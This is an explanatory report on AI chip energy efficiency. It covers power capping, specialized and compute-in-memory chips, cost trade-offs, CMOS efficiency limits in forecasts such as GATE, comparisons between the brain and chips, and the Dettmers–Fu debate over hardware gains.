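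Waiting also explains the best results in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model writes answers and then learns from their scores. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) sets separate clock speeds for writing and for training. When 8 H100s wrote the answers and 32 others trained on them, the two groups took turns, so each spent part of its time waiting for the other. Lower clock speeds saved 28% of the GPUs' energy and reduced throughput by only 0.4%. When the same GPUs did both jobs and rarely waited, the savings in the reported examples were 5 to 12%.

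These savings are hard to achieve automatically because the best clock speeds depend on the model, the batch size and how the GPUs are divided, and they change as answers get longer. Sharma and colleagues wrote a controller that tries out different speeds during the run, and it saved at most 17%. NVIDIA offers ready-made power settings for the B200 that cut power by up to 15% and reduce performance by at most 3%.

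Most of these experiments improved efficiency by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, far less than the 5.6-fold range of the test chip. A GPU's memory does not slow down with its processor, and the rest of the board still draws power even at a low clock speed.

### NVIDIA's 4-bit test chip

*A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test chip built for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The chip measures 0.153 mm² and performs 1,024 4-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, or 512 at 8 bits. According to Dally, using a separate scale factor for every 64 numbers adds only 0.8% to the chip's energy use at 0.67 V.

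The record figure of 95.6 × 10^12 operations per joule applies to a single benchmark layer at 0.46 V, and half of the input values were zeros, which take less energy to multiply. Dally's closing slide attributes this figure to the language model BERT, but Keller and colleagues report 38.7 × 10^12 on BERT-Base at the chip's normal voltage of 0.67 V, and almost exactly the same on the image classifier ResNet-50. The higher voltage explains a factor of 2.1 of the 2.5-fold difference. Keller and colleagues count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, as GPU data sheets do. Dividing 38.7 × 10^12 operations per joule by 1,734 BERT inferences per joule gives 22 billion operations per inference, which is about what the model needs for a short text when counted this way.

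On BERT, the chip is thus 3.1 times as efficient as a B300 running in a server at its rated speed, and 2 to 2.5 times as efficient as Rubin. At its highest voltage, where it probably performs 17 × 10^12 operations per joule, the chip is only 1.4 times as efficient as the B300. Most of the eightfold gap therefore comes from running the chip slowly.

The Next Platform compared the test chip's nearly 100 TOPS/W with about 10 for the H100's generation, a tenfold gain. Dally's slides give 9 TOPS/W for the H100, but its rated 8-bit efficiency is only 2.8, or 5.7 with sparsity. Against the 2.8, the test chip's record is a 34-fold gain, which has three main parts:

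- The shorter number format contributes a factor of about 2.4, the ratio between the chip's own 4-bit and 8-bit results.
- The lower voltage and the easier benchmark together contribute 2.5.
- The remaining factor of 5.7 comes from everything else that sets the two chips apart, including the test chip's simpler control circuits, its lack of external memory and links, and possibly a higher voltage in the H100.

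Only part of that last factor is available to a GPU designer, because a GPU can't do without memory and links.

IBM researchers built a much larger chip (36 mm²) in a 7 nm process. At its normal voltage, it peaks at 16.5 × 10^12 4-bit integer operations per joule. That is less than half the test chip's result on BERT and about the same as Rubin's rated FP4 efficiency. In an 8-bit floating-point format, it achieves 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, only slightly more than the H100.

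### Keeping the weights on the chip

If a chip can hold a whole model, it never has to fetch weights from external memory. IBM's NorthPole, presented in 2023 and made in a 12 nm process, has 224 MB of on-die memory and uses no external memory. IBM reported that the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule with ResNet-50 as a GPU made in a comparable process, which was several generations old by then. ResNet-50 has only about 25 million weights, but a language model with 32 billion 4-bit weights would need more than 70 such chips just to store its weights.

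Compute-in-memory circuits go further and do the arithmetic inside the memory array, so the weights barely move. Digital versions place ordinary logic gates next to the memory cells. TSMC has presented several at ISSCC, the main conference for chip circuits. A 5 nm circuit from 2022 performs 254 × 10^12 4-bit operations per joule, and a 3 nm one from 2024 performs 32.5 × 10^12 12-bit operations per joule. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the 2024 figure is equivalent to about 290 × 10^12 4-bit operations per joule, so efficiency improved little in two years despite the newer process.

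Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS excludes computing inside memory. But the digital circuits that do this use ordinary transistors and wires, so they are good evidence of how much energy 4-bit arithmetic uses today when data travel only a short distance. At 254 × 10^12 operations per joule, each operation uses about 4 fJ, almost 19 times the central estimate of 0.21 fJ.

Analog compute-in-memory represents numbers as voltages or currents and adds them up on a shared wire. Xu and colleagues point out that converting signals between analog and digital form and calibrating imperfect devices can cancel out the energy savings. Analog arrays are also poorly suited to some of a language model's operations, such as comparing a new token with the cached ones, so a digital processor has to perform them.

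The most specialized design builds a model's weights permanently into the wiring of a chip, as *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes. A circuit that always multiplies by 0.375, for example, can shift the input right by two and by three binary places and add the results, which takes fewer gates than a multiplier that must handle any pair of numbers. In Li's model, this reduces the gates per multiply-accumulate from 1,180 to 243. A prototype on a reprogrammable chip saved much less, a factor of 1.8. The start-up Taalas is pursuing the same idea commercially.

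Li calculates 4.05 pJ per multiply-accumulate in a 28 nm process at 0.9 V, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, compared with 201 pJ for a GPU. Nobody has built the chip. The 50-fold gain depends on the GPU fetching each 8-bit weight from memory, at 20 pJ per bit, and using it only once. At 4.05 pJ, the chip would perform 0.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, less than a fifth of the H100's rated 8-bit efficiency. This is partly because of the older process, but wires use most of the energy in the model, 4.0 of the 4.05 pJ, while arithmetic uses 0.05 pJ.

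In the table, the designs fall between the B300 and the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The figures for the B300 and Rubin cover a whole GPU, including its memory.

| Chip or circuit | Process and conditions | 4-bit operations per joule (10^12) | Relative to the B300 | Gap to 4.7 × 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | 28 nm, modelled, 8-bit inputs | 0.5 | 0.04 | 9,500-fold |
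| B300 in a server | rated speed and power | 12.3 | 1 | 380-fold |
| IBM research chip | 7 nm, normal voltage, peak | 16.5 | 1.3 | 280-fold |
| Rubin | rated speed and power | 15.2 to 19.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 240- to 310-fold |
| NVIDIA test chip on BERT | 5 nm, 0.67 V | 38.7 | 3.1 | 120-fold |
| NVIDIA test chip, best layer | 5 nm, 0.46 V, half of inputs zero | 95.6 | 7.8 | 49-fold |
| TSMC compute-in-memory circuit | 5 nm, memory array and its logic only | 254 | 21 | 19-fold |

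The pattern is fairly regular. The more of a working computer a design includes, the closer it is to the GPUs.

### From a circuit to a computer

The test chip's eightfold advantage over the B300 would shrink to about 2.5-fold if the energy of fetching weights from memory were included. At 95.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, the chip uses 21 fJ per multiply-accumulate. Fetching a 4-bit weight from HBM4 memory, at about 3.1 pJ per bit, takes 12.4 pJ, as much energy as 590 multiply-accumulates. If each weight is used in 280 multiply-accumulates, the reuse a B200 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy in FP8, memory adds 44 fJ to each one and efficiency falls to about 31 × 10^12 operations per joule.

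The power used by the rest of the server reduces the gain further. NVIDIA's eight-GPU B300 server draws 14.5 kW, including 8.8 kW for the GPUs. Chips that perform 31 × 10^12 operations per joule would need about 3.5 kW to match the GPUs' rated speed. With the remaining 5.7 kW unchanged, the server would draw 9.2 kW and be 1.6 times as efficient. Fans would have less heat to remove, so the true gain would be a little higher, but still far below eightfold.

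Running the test chip at low voltage saves energy but requires more silicon for the same throughput. At 0.46 V, the chip performs about 0.31 × 10^12 operations per second, so matching one B300 in a server would take 43,000 copies. They would draw only about 140 W, but their total area would be about 6,600 mm², eight times the area of an H100 die, excluding memory and links. At the highest voltage, 3,700 copies with a total area of 570 mm² would be enough, but they would draw roughly 790 W if the chip performs 17 × 10^12 operations per joule at that voltage.

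**Flexibility.** A specialized chip saves energy on the operations its designers planned for. Xu and colleagues warn that when a new model contains an operation the chip does not support, an ordinary processor has to run it, and moving the data there and back also uses energy. They want efficiency figures to be reported with the batch size, text length and precision, and to include the power used by the whole machine.

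Li's proposed chip would draw about 1 W while running a 7-billion-weight model at 20 tokens per second. But it has no memory for the conversation, so a host processor would have to do that part of the work, and the whole system would draw 7 to 12 W. Li estimates the system's gain over a GPU at 10- to 15-fold instead of 50-fold.

That system would use 0.35 to 0.6 J per token. A B200 that serves hundreds of users has used 0.15 J per token on a model more than four times as large. The fixed-weight chip could therefore save energy on a laptop with one user, where a GPU reuses its weights very little, but not in a busy data centre. Exstill's unbuilt chips for small models would keep both weights and conversations on the die. They would not need a host processor, but they would be just as specialized.

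### The price of slowing down

Owners run GPUs fast because the hardware costs far more than the power. By Ho and colleagues' 2023 figures, an H100 cost about $30,000, while five years of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cost $3,000. In the Llama test, capping an H100 at 400 W during training would have saved about $1,300 of that electricity cost, but the GPU would have done 18% less work, equivalent to losing $5,400 of its purchase price.

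A simple formula covers the general case. Let K be the price of the hardware and E the cost of its electricity over its lifetime at full speed. If slowing it down leaves a share s of its speed and a share p of its power, each unit of work becomes cheaper when

E/K > (1 − s)/(s − p)

The next table applies the formula to the experiments above. The H100 rows again assume that the GPU draws as much power as its cap allows.

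| Measure | Speed kept | Power kept | Electricity cost needed, as a share of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 writing text at 1,590 instead of 1,980 MHz | over 99.9% | 92% | about 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on 40 H100s | 99.6% | 72% | about 1% |
| NVIDIA's power settings for the B200 | 97% | 85% | 25% |
| H100 training at 400 W | 82% | 57% | 72% |
| H100 inference at 300 W | 67% | 43% | 135% |
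| Test chip at 0.46 instead of 1.05 V | 9% | 1.5% | 1,300% |

In 2023 the electricity to run an H100 cost a tenth as much as the chip, so only the first two measures would have paid for themselves. Owners probably passed those up for practical reasons, since someone has to find the right clock speed for each workload. Near-threshold operation would have paid for itself only if electricity had cost 13 times as much as the chip.

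Electricity matters more for current GPUs because they draw more power. At the same price per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity costs $6,100 for a B300 rated at 1,400 W and $7,900 to $10,100 for a Rubin. Electricity would again equal a tenth of the purchase price only if a Rubin cost $79,000 to $101,000. If a Rubin cost $50,000, a figure used only for illustration, electricity would equal 16 to 20% of the purchase price.

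The share is higher if the owner also pays for the rest of the site's power. Power for each Rubin GPU then costs about $11,000 over five years using NVIDIA's planning figure of 2.5 kW per GPU, or $19,000 using Epoch AI's overhead multiplier. If the whole site's power falls in proportion to the GPU's, settings like those for the B200 would save money if a GPU and its share of the rack cost less than $44,000 by the first estimate or $77,000 by the second. That makes mild power saving a reasonable choice in 2026. A cut as deep as the H100's 400 W cap would save money only if they cost less than $15,000 or $27,000 respectively, and both figures are below the price of an H100 in 2023.

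The price of a GPU includes its maker's profit, so it overstates the cost of producing more silicon. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the cost of powering such chips was becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing one more of them. A company that designs its own chips pays closer to the manufacturing cost. If it spends the same on manufacturing and electricity, the formula's left side equals 1, and a cut like the 400 W cap would save it money. Such a company therefore has a reason that GPU buyers lack to use more silicon at a lower voltage.

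### When the power supply is the limit

At a site that cannot get more electricity, the work done per kilowatt matters more than the price per kilowatt-hour. Capping H100s at 400 W would let the site run 1.75 times as many on the same power. Each would run at 82% of full speed, so together they would train 1.44 times as fast. However, the site would have to buy 75% more GPUs to get 44% more output. At the 2023 price of $30,000 per H100, adding the output of one full-speed H100 this way would cost about $51,000. An owner with customers waiting and no hope of a larger grid connection may still find that worthwhile.

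Power limits alone won't bring near-threshold chips into data centres soon. By the same calculation, running the test chip at 0.46 V instead of 1.05 V would let a site do 5.6 times as much work on the same power, but the site would need about 65 times as many chips.

NVIDIA now sells software for sites with limited power. In NVIDIA's budget for a 100 MW site, the building uses 20 MW, racks lose 10 MW, and another 10 MW is lost to failures, restarts and similar interruptions, which leaves 60 MW for AI work. Operators also reserve enough power for every rack to draw its maximum at once, although the racks rarely do. The software moves unused power between racks and applies power settings suited to each workload.

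In NVIDIA's inference tests, this reduced the power a site has to reserve per rack from 125 to 90 kW for the GB200 (a rack of Blackwell GPUs) and from 136 to 101 kW for Vera Rubin. A site could then hold 39% more GB200 racks or 35% more Vera Rubin racks. NVIDIA reports that the workloads ran as fast as before and that performance per watt improved about 1.5-fold for the GB200 and 1.3- to 1.4-fold for Vera Rubin.

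Most of that gain matches the reduction in reserved power. If a rack never drew its full 136 kW, reserving only 101 kW for it does not reduce the energy it uses, so operations per joule probably improve by less than NVIDIA's figures for performance per watt.

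## How AI forecasters use and dispute the estimates

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much computation developers will have, and energy efficiency determines how much power that computation needs. Epoch AI found that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued while efficiency improved by 40% a year, power use would grow 1.9-fold a year. Once efficiency stopped improving, computation could still grow, but keeping that pace would require power to grow 2.6-fold a year too.

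### When chips would reach the limit

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that CMOS chips can become 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100 of 2022. Epoch AI puts the improvement in leading AI chips' efficiency at 40% a year. At that rate, a 207-fold gain takes ln 207 / ln 1.4, or 15.8 years, so chips would reach the limit around 2038. One standard deviation in the estimate is a factor of five, or 4.8 years of progress, which gives a range of about 2033 to 2043.

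The range reflects only the uncertainty about the limit. The next table also varies the rate of progress and the starting point. The tenfold row applies Frank and Edwards's estimate, which covers only switching energy, to a whole chip.

| Starting point | Remaining gain | Gain per year | Year chips reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2022 | 207-fold | 40% | 2038 |
| H100, 2022 | 207-fold | 29% | 2043 |
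| H100, 2022 | 10-fold | 40% | 2029 |
| Rubin, 2026, FP4 | 240- to 310-fold | 40% | 2042 to 2043 |
| Rubin, 2026, FP16 | 130- to 170-fold | 40% | 2040 to 2041 |
| Rubin, 2026, FP16 | 130- to 170-fold | 5 to 12%, the pace since the H100 | 2069 or later |

In the last row, the limit is far off only because FP16 efficiency has improved slowly since 2022, so a late date is not necessarily good news for chip makers.

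The 207-fold gain is for FP16 operations, so comparing FP4 efficiency with it makes the limit look closer than it is. Rubin's FP4 efficiency is 11 to 14 times the H100's FP16 efficiency, which would be almost half of the 207-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. If operations count equally regardless of format, the gain available from the H100's FP16 efficiency is about 3,300-fold.

An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), uses a different method and reaches an earlier date. It estimates when GPUs will stop getting faster because transistors can no longer shrink. It found that transistor size and the number of processor cores explained almost all progress in speed across 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. In the model, transistors stop shrinking between about 0.7 and 3 nm. Designers can then still fit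 more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors for each, until that also reaches its limit.

The median dates for these two limits were 2030 and 2033. Epoch AI concluded that GPU speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FP32 operations per second. Those speeds exclude Tensor Cores. With them, the H100 already performs about 10^15 FP16 operations per second.

The model measures transistor size by the name of the manufacturing process, which is a weakness. Its median assumed limit is 1.5 nm, and TSMC plans to start producing A14, named for 14 ångströms (1.4 nm), in 2028. But the silicon sheets in today's most advanced transistors are 5 to 7 nm thick, and neighbouring gates are more than 40 nm apart. Process names will therefore pass the median limit while the transistors themselves are still much larger. The model also predicts speed per chip and does not explicitly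 account for heat, so it is of little use for estimating operations per joule.

### The cap in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation could change the economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, the resulting computation automates tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. The model includes technical limits in two places.

One is a limit on how much computation a dollar of hardware can buy. In *GATE*, progress slows down gradually as hardware approaches this limit. The model multiplies the normal growth rate by

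(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

where H is the current level, H_0 the starting level and H_max the limit. When hardware is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, it improves at half the normal rate.

Applying the same formula to energy efficiency changes the forecast substantially. If efficiency starts at the H100's level, initially grows by 40% a year and has a limit 207 times as high, chips would be only 29 times as efficient as the H100 by 2038, when the simple calculation has them reaching the limit. They would not reach half of the limit until about 2054. For 2026, the curve gives a 3.3-fold gain. Rubin's actual gain over the H100 is 2.7- to 3.4-fold at FP8 but only 1.2- to 1.6-fold at FP16, so it is too early to tell which curve fits better.

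The other limit is a cap on the world's usable computation, set at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. Epoch AI took 4 × 10^15 FLOP/J from Ho and colleagues as the maximum efficiency of CMOS and multiplied it by 1% of the solar energy that Earth receives in a year. That 1% is about 5 × 10^22 J, or an average of 1,600 TW, which is more than 50,000 times the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for running all the AI chips sold as of 2025. The cap exists because the planet can get rid of only so much heat without warming.

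The cap takes effect smoothly. If the world owns chips that could perform Q operations a year and the cap is C, the number it can use is Q/(1 + Q/C). Chips with a total capacity of a tenth of the cap lose 9% of their output, and chips with a capacity equal to the cap lose half.

The next table shows how the cap depends on its inputs.

| Assumption | Cap (FLOP a year) |
|---|---|
| As published | 2 × 10^38 |
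| 0.1% of sunlight instead of 1% | 2 × 10^37 |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate, converted to FP16 | 1.5 × 10^37 |
| The same, one standard deviation lower or higher | 3 × 10^36 to 7 × 10^37 |
| The H100's rated FP16 efficiency | 7 × 10^34 |

The FP16 row matters because the published cap mixes two number formats. Its efficiency figure is for FP4 operations, but *GATE* uses the H100's FP16 speed, 10^15 FLOP/s. Using FP16 for both makes the cap about 14 times lower.

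A larger problem is that the cap is constant, so it is based on maximum efficiency even when the simulated world still uses much less efficient chips. As the last row shows, performing 2 × 10^38 operations a year on H100s would take almost 30 times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight.

These errors affect the timing of AI progress less than their size suggests. At the H100's rated efficiency, the chips sold as of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10^29 FP16 operations a year. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would take about 21 years to reach the published cap and 18 to reach the FP16 version. The cap also applies only to raw operations. *GATE* multiplies usable computation by a separate factor for better software, so AI systems can keep improving after the hardware reaches its cap.

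### The price of computation at the limit

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 J of electricity. That would power about 10^22 FP16 operations at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit, 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. An H100 running at its rated speed performs 5 × 10^19 operations on the same amount of electricity. AMD's example training run of 9.87 × 10^24 operations would use about $900,000 of electricity on the company's 2024 racks and about $950 at the limit. The $950 excludes electricity for the rest of the data centre, which would multiply the cost by 2.4 if overheads stayed in proportion.

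Hardware would have to become much cheaper before this limit mattered. An H100 that costs $30,000 and runs at its rated speed for five years performs about 5 × 10^18 operations per dollar of hardware. The hardware cost per operation would need to fall by a factor of about 2,000 to match the cost of electricity per operation at the limit.

The limit does constrain very long-range forecasts. Epoch AI reports that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy assumed that the price of computation would fall by around six orders of magnitude before leveling off. Over five years, an H100 costs about $33,000, of which $3,000 is electricity. If the hardware were free and efficiency rose 207-fold, the central estimate of the limit, the cost of an FP16 operation would fall about 2,200-fold, or by 3.3 orders of magnitude. Counting FP4 operations as equal to FP16 ones would raise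 this to 4.6 orders of magnitude. The rest of the assumed fall would have to come from cheaper electricity, a limit higher than the central estimate, or machines outside the current paradigm.

Some published prices are unreliable. For the GPUs at the end of its transistor model, Epoch AI gives 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. But a GPU running at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second performs about that many operations in total over three years, so the published figure is right only if the GPU costs about a dollar. At $1,000 per GPU, the figure would be 10^19 to 10^20 operations per dollar.

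*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post, treats 10^22 operations per euro as a physical limit. One reply objected that the figure rested on conservative assumptions about current technology. Physics alone does allow far more. Forethought estimates that current chips are about 6 orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, though it expects only about 2 of those to be gained within the current paradigm. A reply also argued that about 3 MWh is enough to train a highly intelligent brain, and priced this energy at $30 at most. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs $300.

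### Whether the brain is near the limit

The brain runs on about 20 W, so forecasters often compare chips with it. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, said the brain was about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If so, an AI that could design its own hardware might far outperform the brain on the same power.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, disagreed. His own summary appears in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 post that offered money for a review of his claims. He argues that:

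- reliable computation needs many times the Landauer energy per bit;
- wires use energy in much the same way as switches, because moving a bit means passing it along a chain of tiny elements;
- reversible computers avoid these costs but are too large, slow or sensitive to noise to be practical;
- the brain is therefore close to the best practical 10 W computer, and chips are approaching the same limit as transistors stop shrinking.

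He put the GPUs of 2021 within one or two orders of magnitude of their own practical limit.

Cannell estimated that a reliable signal needs roughly 100 fJ per bit for each millimetre of wire. If he is right, wires have almost no room to improve, because Dally gives the same figure for today's chips. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes rejects the idea that a wire copies a bit from one element to the next. When a transistor slowly raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire at nearly the same time, so nothing has to copy or erase a bit on the way.

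Byrnes estimates that a signal of about 0.7 mV would be enough to stand out from thermal noise in a wire. Chips use about 500 mV or more because transistors need it. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so chips lose about 500,000 times as much energy as the smaller signal would, which he rounds to six orders of magnitude.

Removing that loss would take new components, such as a tiny converter that raises the voltage in front of every transistor or a different kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes calls this "very hard but not impossible" and doesn't expect it soon. With ordinary transistors, his formula gives a wire energy close to Cannell's. His argument therefore refutes a physical limit on wires but adds little to estimates of how much conventional CMOS can improve. Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.245 V, as in the midpoint of Ho and colleagues'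 range, would cut wire energy only eightfold.

Cannell estimates that an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision, like the one he thinks a synapse performs, needs about 6,000 electronvolts, or 1 fJ. An analog signal consists of many charged particles, and their number fluctuates randomly by about its square root. Distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit signal therefore takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. A 4-bit signal has only 16 levels, so it takes roughly 256 particles.

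DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, points out that physics doesn't require analog signals. A digital multiplication that erases its two 8-bit inputs could in theory use under 0.32 electronvolts, about 19,000 times less, if every intermediate step were reversible. Cannell answered that he had meant ordinary irreversible computers, and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future.

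With that qualification, Cannell's figure of 1 fJ is close to other estimates for CMOS, such as Ho and colleagues' central value of 0.85 fJ for an 8-bit operation. Rubin uses 100 to 130 fJ at its rated speed, so Cannell's argument is compatible with about two orders of magnitude of further progress, but not six.

A commenter on the prize post doubted that the brain could be anywhere near a limit, because a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one signal and then has to pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts the weight as the brain learns, and that the analog multiplication needs many particles to be accurate. The commenter was not convinced that this explained so many molecules. The number of particles needed depends heavily on precision. Cannell thinks stored weights need about 8 bits for learning, but a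 synapse that only had to multiply at 4 bits could use far fewer particles.

Another commenter thought that the dispute hardly mattered for the risks of AI. Even a system that drew 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or about 20 kW, would cost only $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell noted that the world's power output, which he put at under 5 TW, would run only 250 million such systems. He agreed that GPU supply was the tighter constraint at the time.

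### Comparing the brain with actual chips

Frank and Edwards compared the brain with an H100 on a slide. They assumed the brain has 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing 0.7 times a second on 20 W, which gives 28.6 fJ per synaptic event. They put the H100 at 253 fJ per 8-bit operation and concluded that it was only about 8 times less efficient than the brain.

The H100 figure of 253 fJ per operation is wrong. Dividing the slide's 700 W by its 3.96 × 10^15 operations per second gives 177 fJ. A chip would have to draw 1,000 W to use 253 fJ at that speed. The speed also assumes sparsity, and at the dense speed the H100 uses 354 fJ per operation, 12 times the figure for a synaptic event.

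In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) uses the same power and firing rate but assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which gives an estimate of 3.5 to 35 × 10^12 synaptic events per joule for the brain. The top of that range matches Frank and Edwards's 28.6 fJ per event, and the bottom is 286 fJ. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used fall below the range. The table compares both ends with NVIDIA's chips, using dense speeds except where noted.

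| Chip and format | Energy per operation | Relative to 28.6 fJ | Relative to 286 fJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8, as on the slide | 253 fJ | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| H100, FP8, corrected, with sparsity | 177 fJ | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| H100, FP8 | 354 fJ | 12 | 1.2 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 103 to 132 fJ | 3.6 to 4.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 51 to 66 fJ | 1.8 to 2.3 | 0.2 |

Rubin's efficiency falls within the estimated range for the brain in both formats. This comparison counts each synaptic event as one operation. If an event counts as a multiply-accumulate, which is two operations, the brain looks twice as efficient.

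Accounting for memory access changes the result much more. A synapse stores its own weight, while a GPU has to fetch weights from external memory. Fetching one 8-bit weight from HBM4 takes about 24 pJ, or 80 to 840 times the energy of a synaptic event. GPUs come close to the brain's efficiency only when they reuse each fetched weight many times.

The same is true of whole tasks. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the brain of a person speaking 200 words a minute uses about 6 J per word. Assuming two tokens per word, the B200 tested by Chung and colleagues used about 0.3 J per word while handling up to 512 requests at once, and the 70-billion-weight model that Yang and Armour ran on eight H100s, one request at a time, used 66 J per word.

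Olin-Ammentorp therefore sees memory and learning as better reasons to study the brain than energy per operation. He estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 TB, at least 200 times as much as the largest chip in his survey. He also finds that a human body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion weights.

These comparisons don't set a limit for CMOS, because the brain uses different components and runs far more slowly. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, an 8-bit operation in CMOS could eventually use 34 to 340 times less energy than a synaptic event.

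### The dispute between Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025 two researchers in AI efficiency disagreed about how much more hardware could contribute. Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running models at low precision, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Dettmers argued from what he called the physical reality of computation that gains from GPUs were nearly exhausted. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

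Dettmers's main concern is data movement. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he stresses the von Neumann bottleneck, the time and energy needed to move data between a processor and separate memory. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he writes that research on low precision and other kinds of efficiency, his former field, was already reaching diminishing returns when he left it in August 2024. He says NVIDIA built his findings on low-precision formats into its Blackwell GPUs.

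Fu replies that developers waste much of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarizes his case, leading training runs reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and inference often reaches less than 10%. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, and training in FP4 to bring another tenfold gain in performance. He adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so they do not yet show what clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs can do.

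Efficiency at 16-bit precision has not improved between the B200 and the chips of 2026, which supports Dettmers. But in FP8 and FP4, Rubin performs roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times as many operations per joule as the B200, so low precision has improved efficiency more than his remark about diminishing returns suggests. Low precision can now provide few further gains, and it helps actual workloads less than the chips' ratings suggest.

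Measurements on Blackwell GPUs support Fu's figures for training and for inference with few users, but GPUs do better at inference with large batches.

Even so, better use of current chips is unlikely to make them ten times more energy-efficient. Because busy chips draw more power, raising training utilization from 20% to 50% would bring only a 1.9-fold gain, and raising it to 100% only a 3.8-fold gain. Moving training from FP8 to FP4 would double these gains on Rubin, to 3.8-fold and 7.6-fold, if models could learn equally well with so few bits. For inference, much of the gain would have to come from larger batches, which make users wait longer.

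Fu's point about larger clusters concerns the amount of hardware, not its efficiency. At NVIDIA's planning figure of 2.5 kW each, 100,000 Rubin GPUs need 250 MW. Even the 3.8-fold gain from perfect utilization equals only about four years of progress at 40% a year, and developers can achieve it only once.
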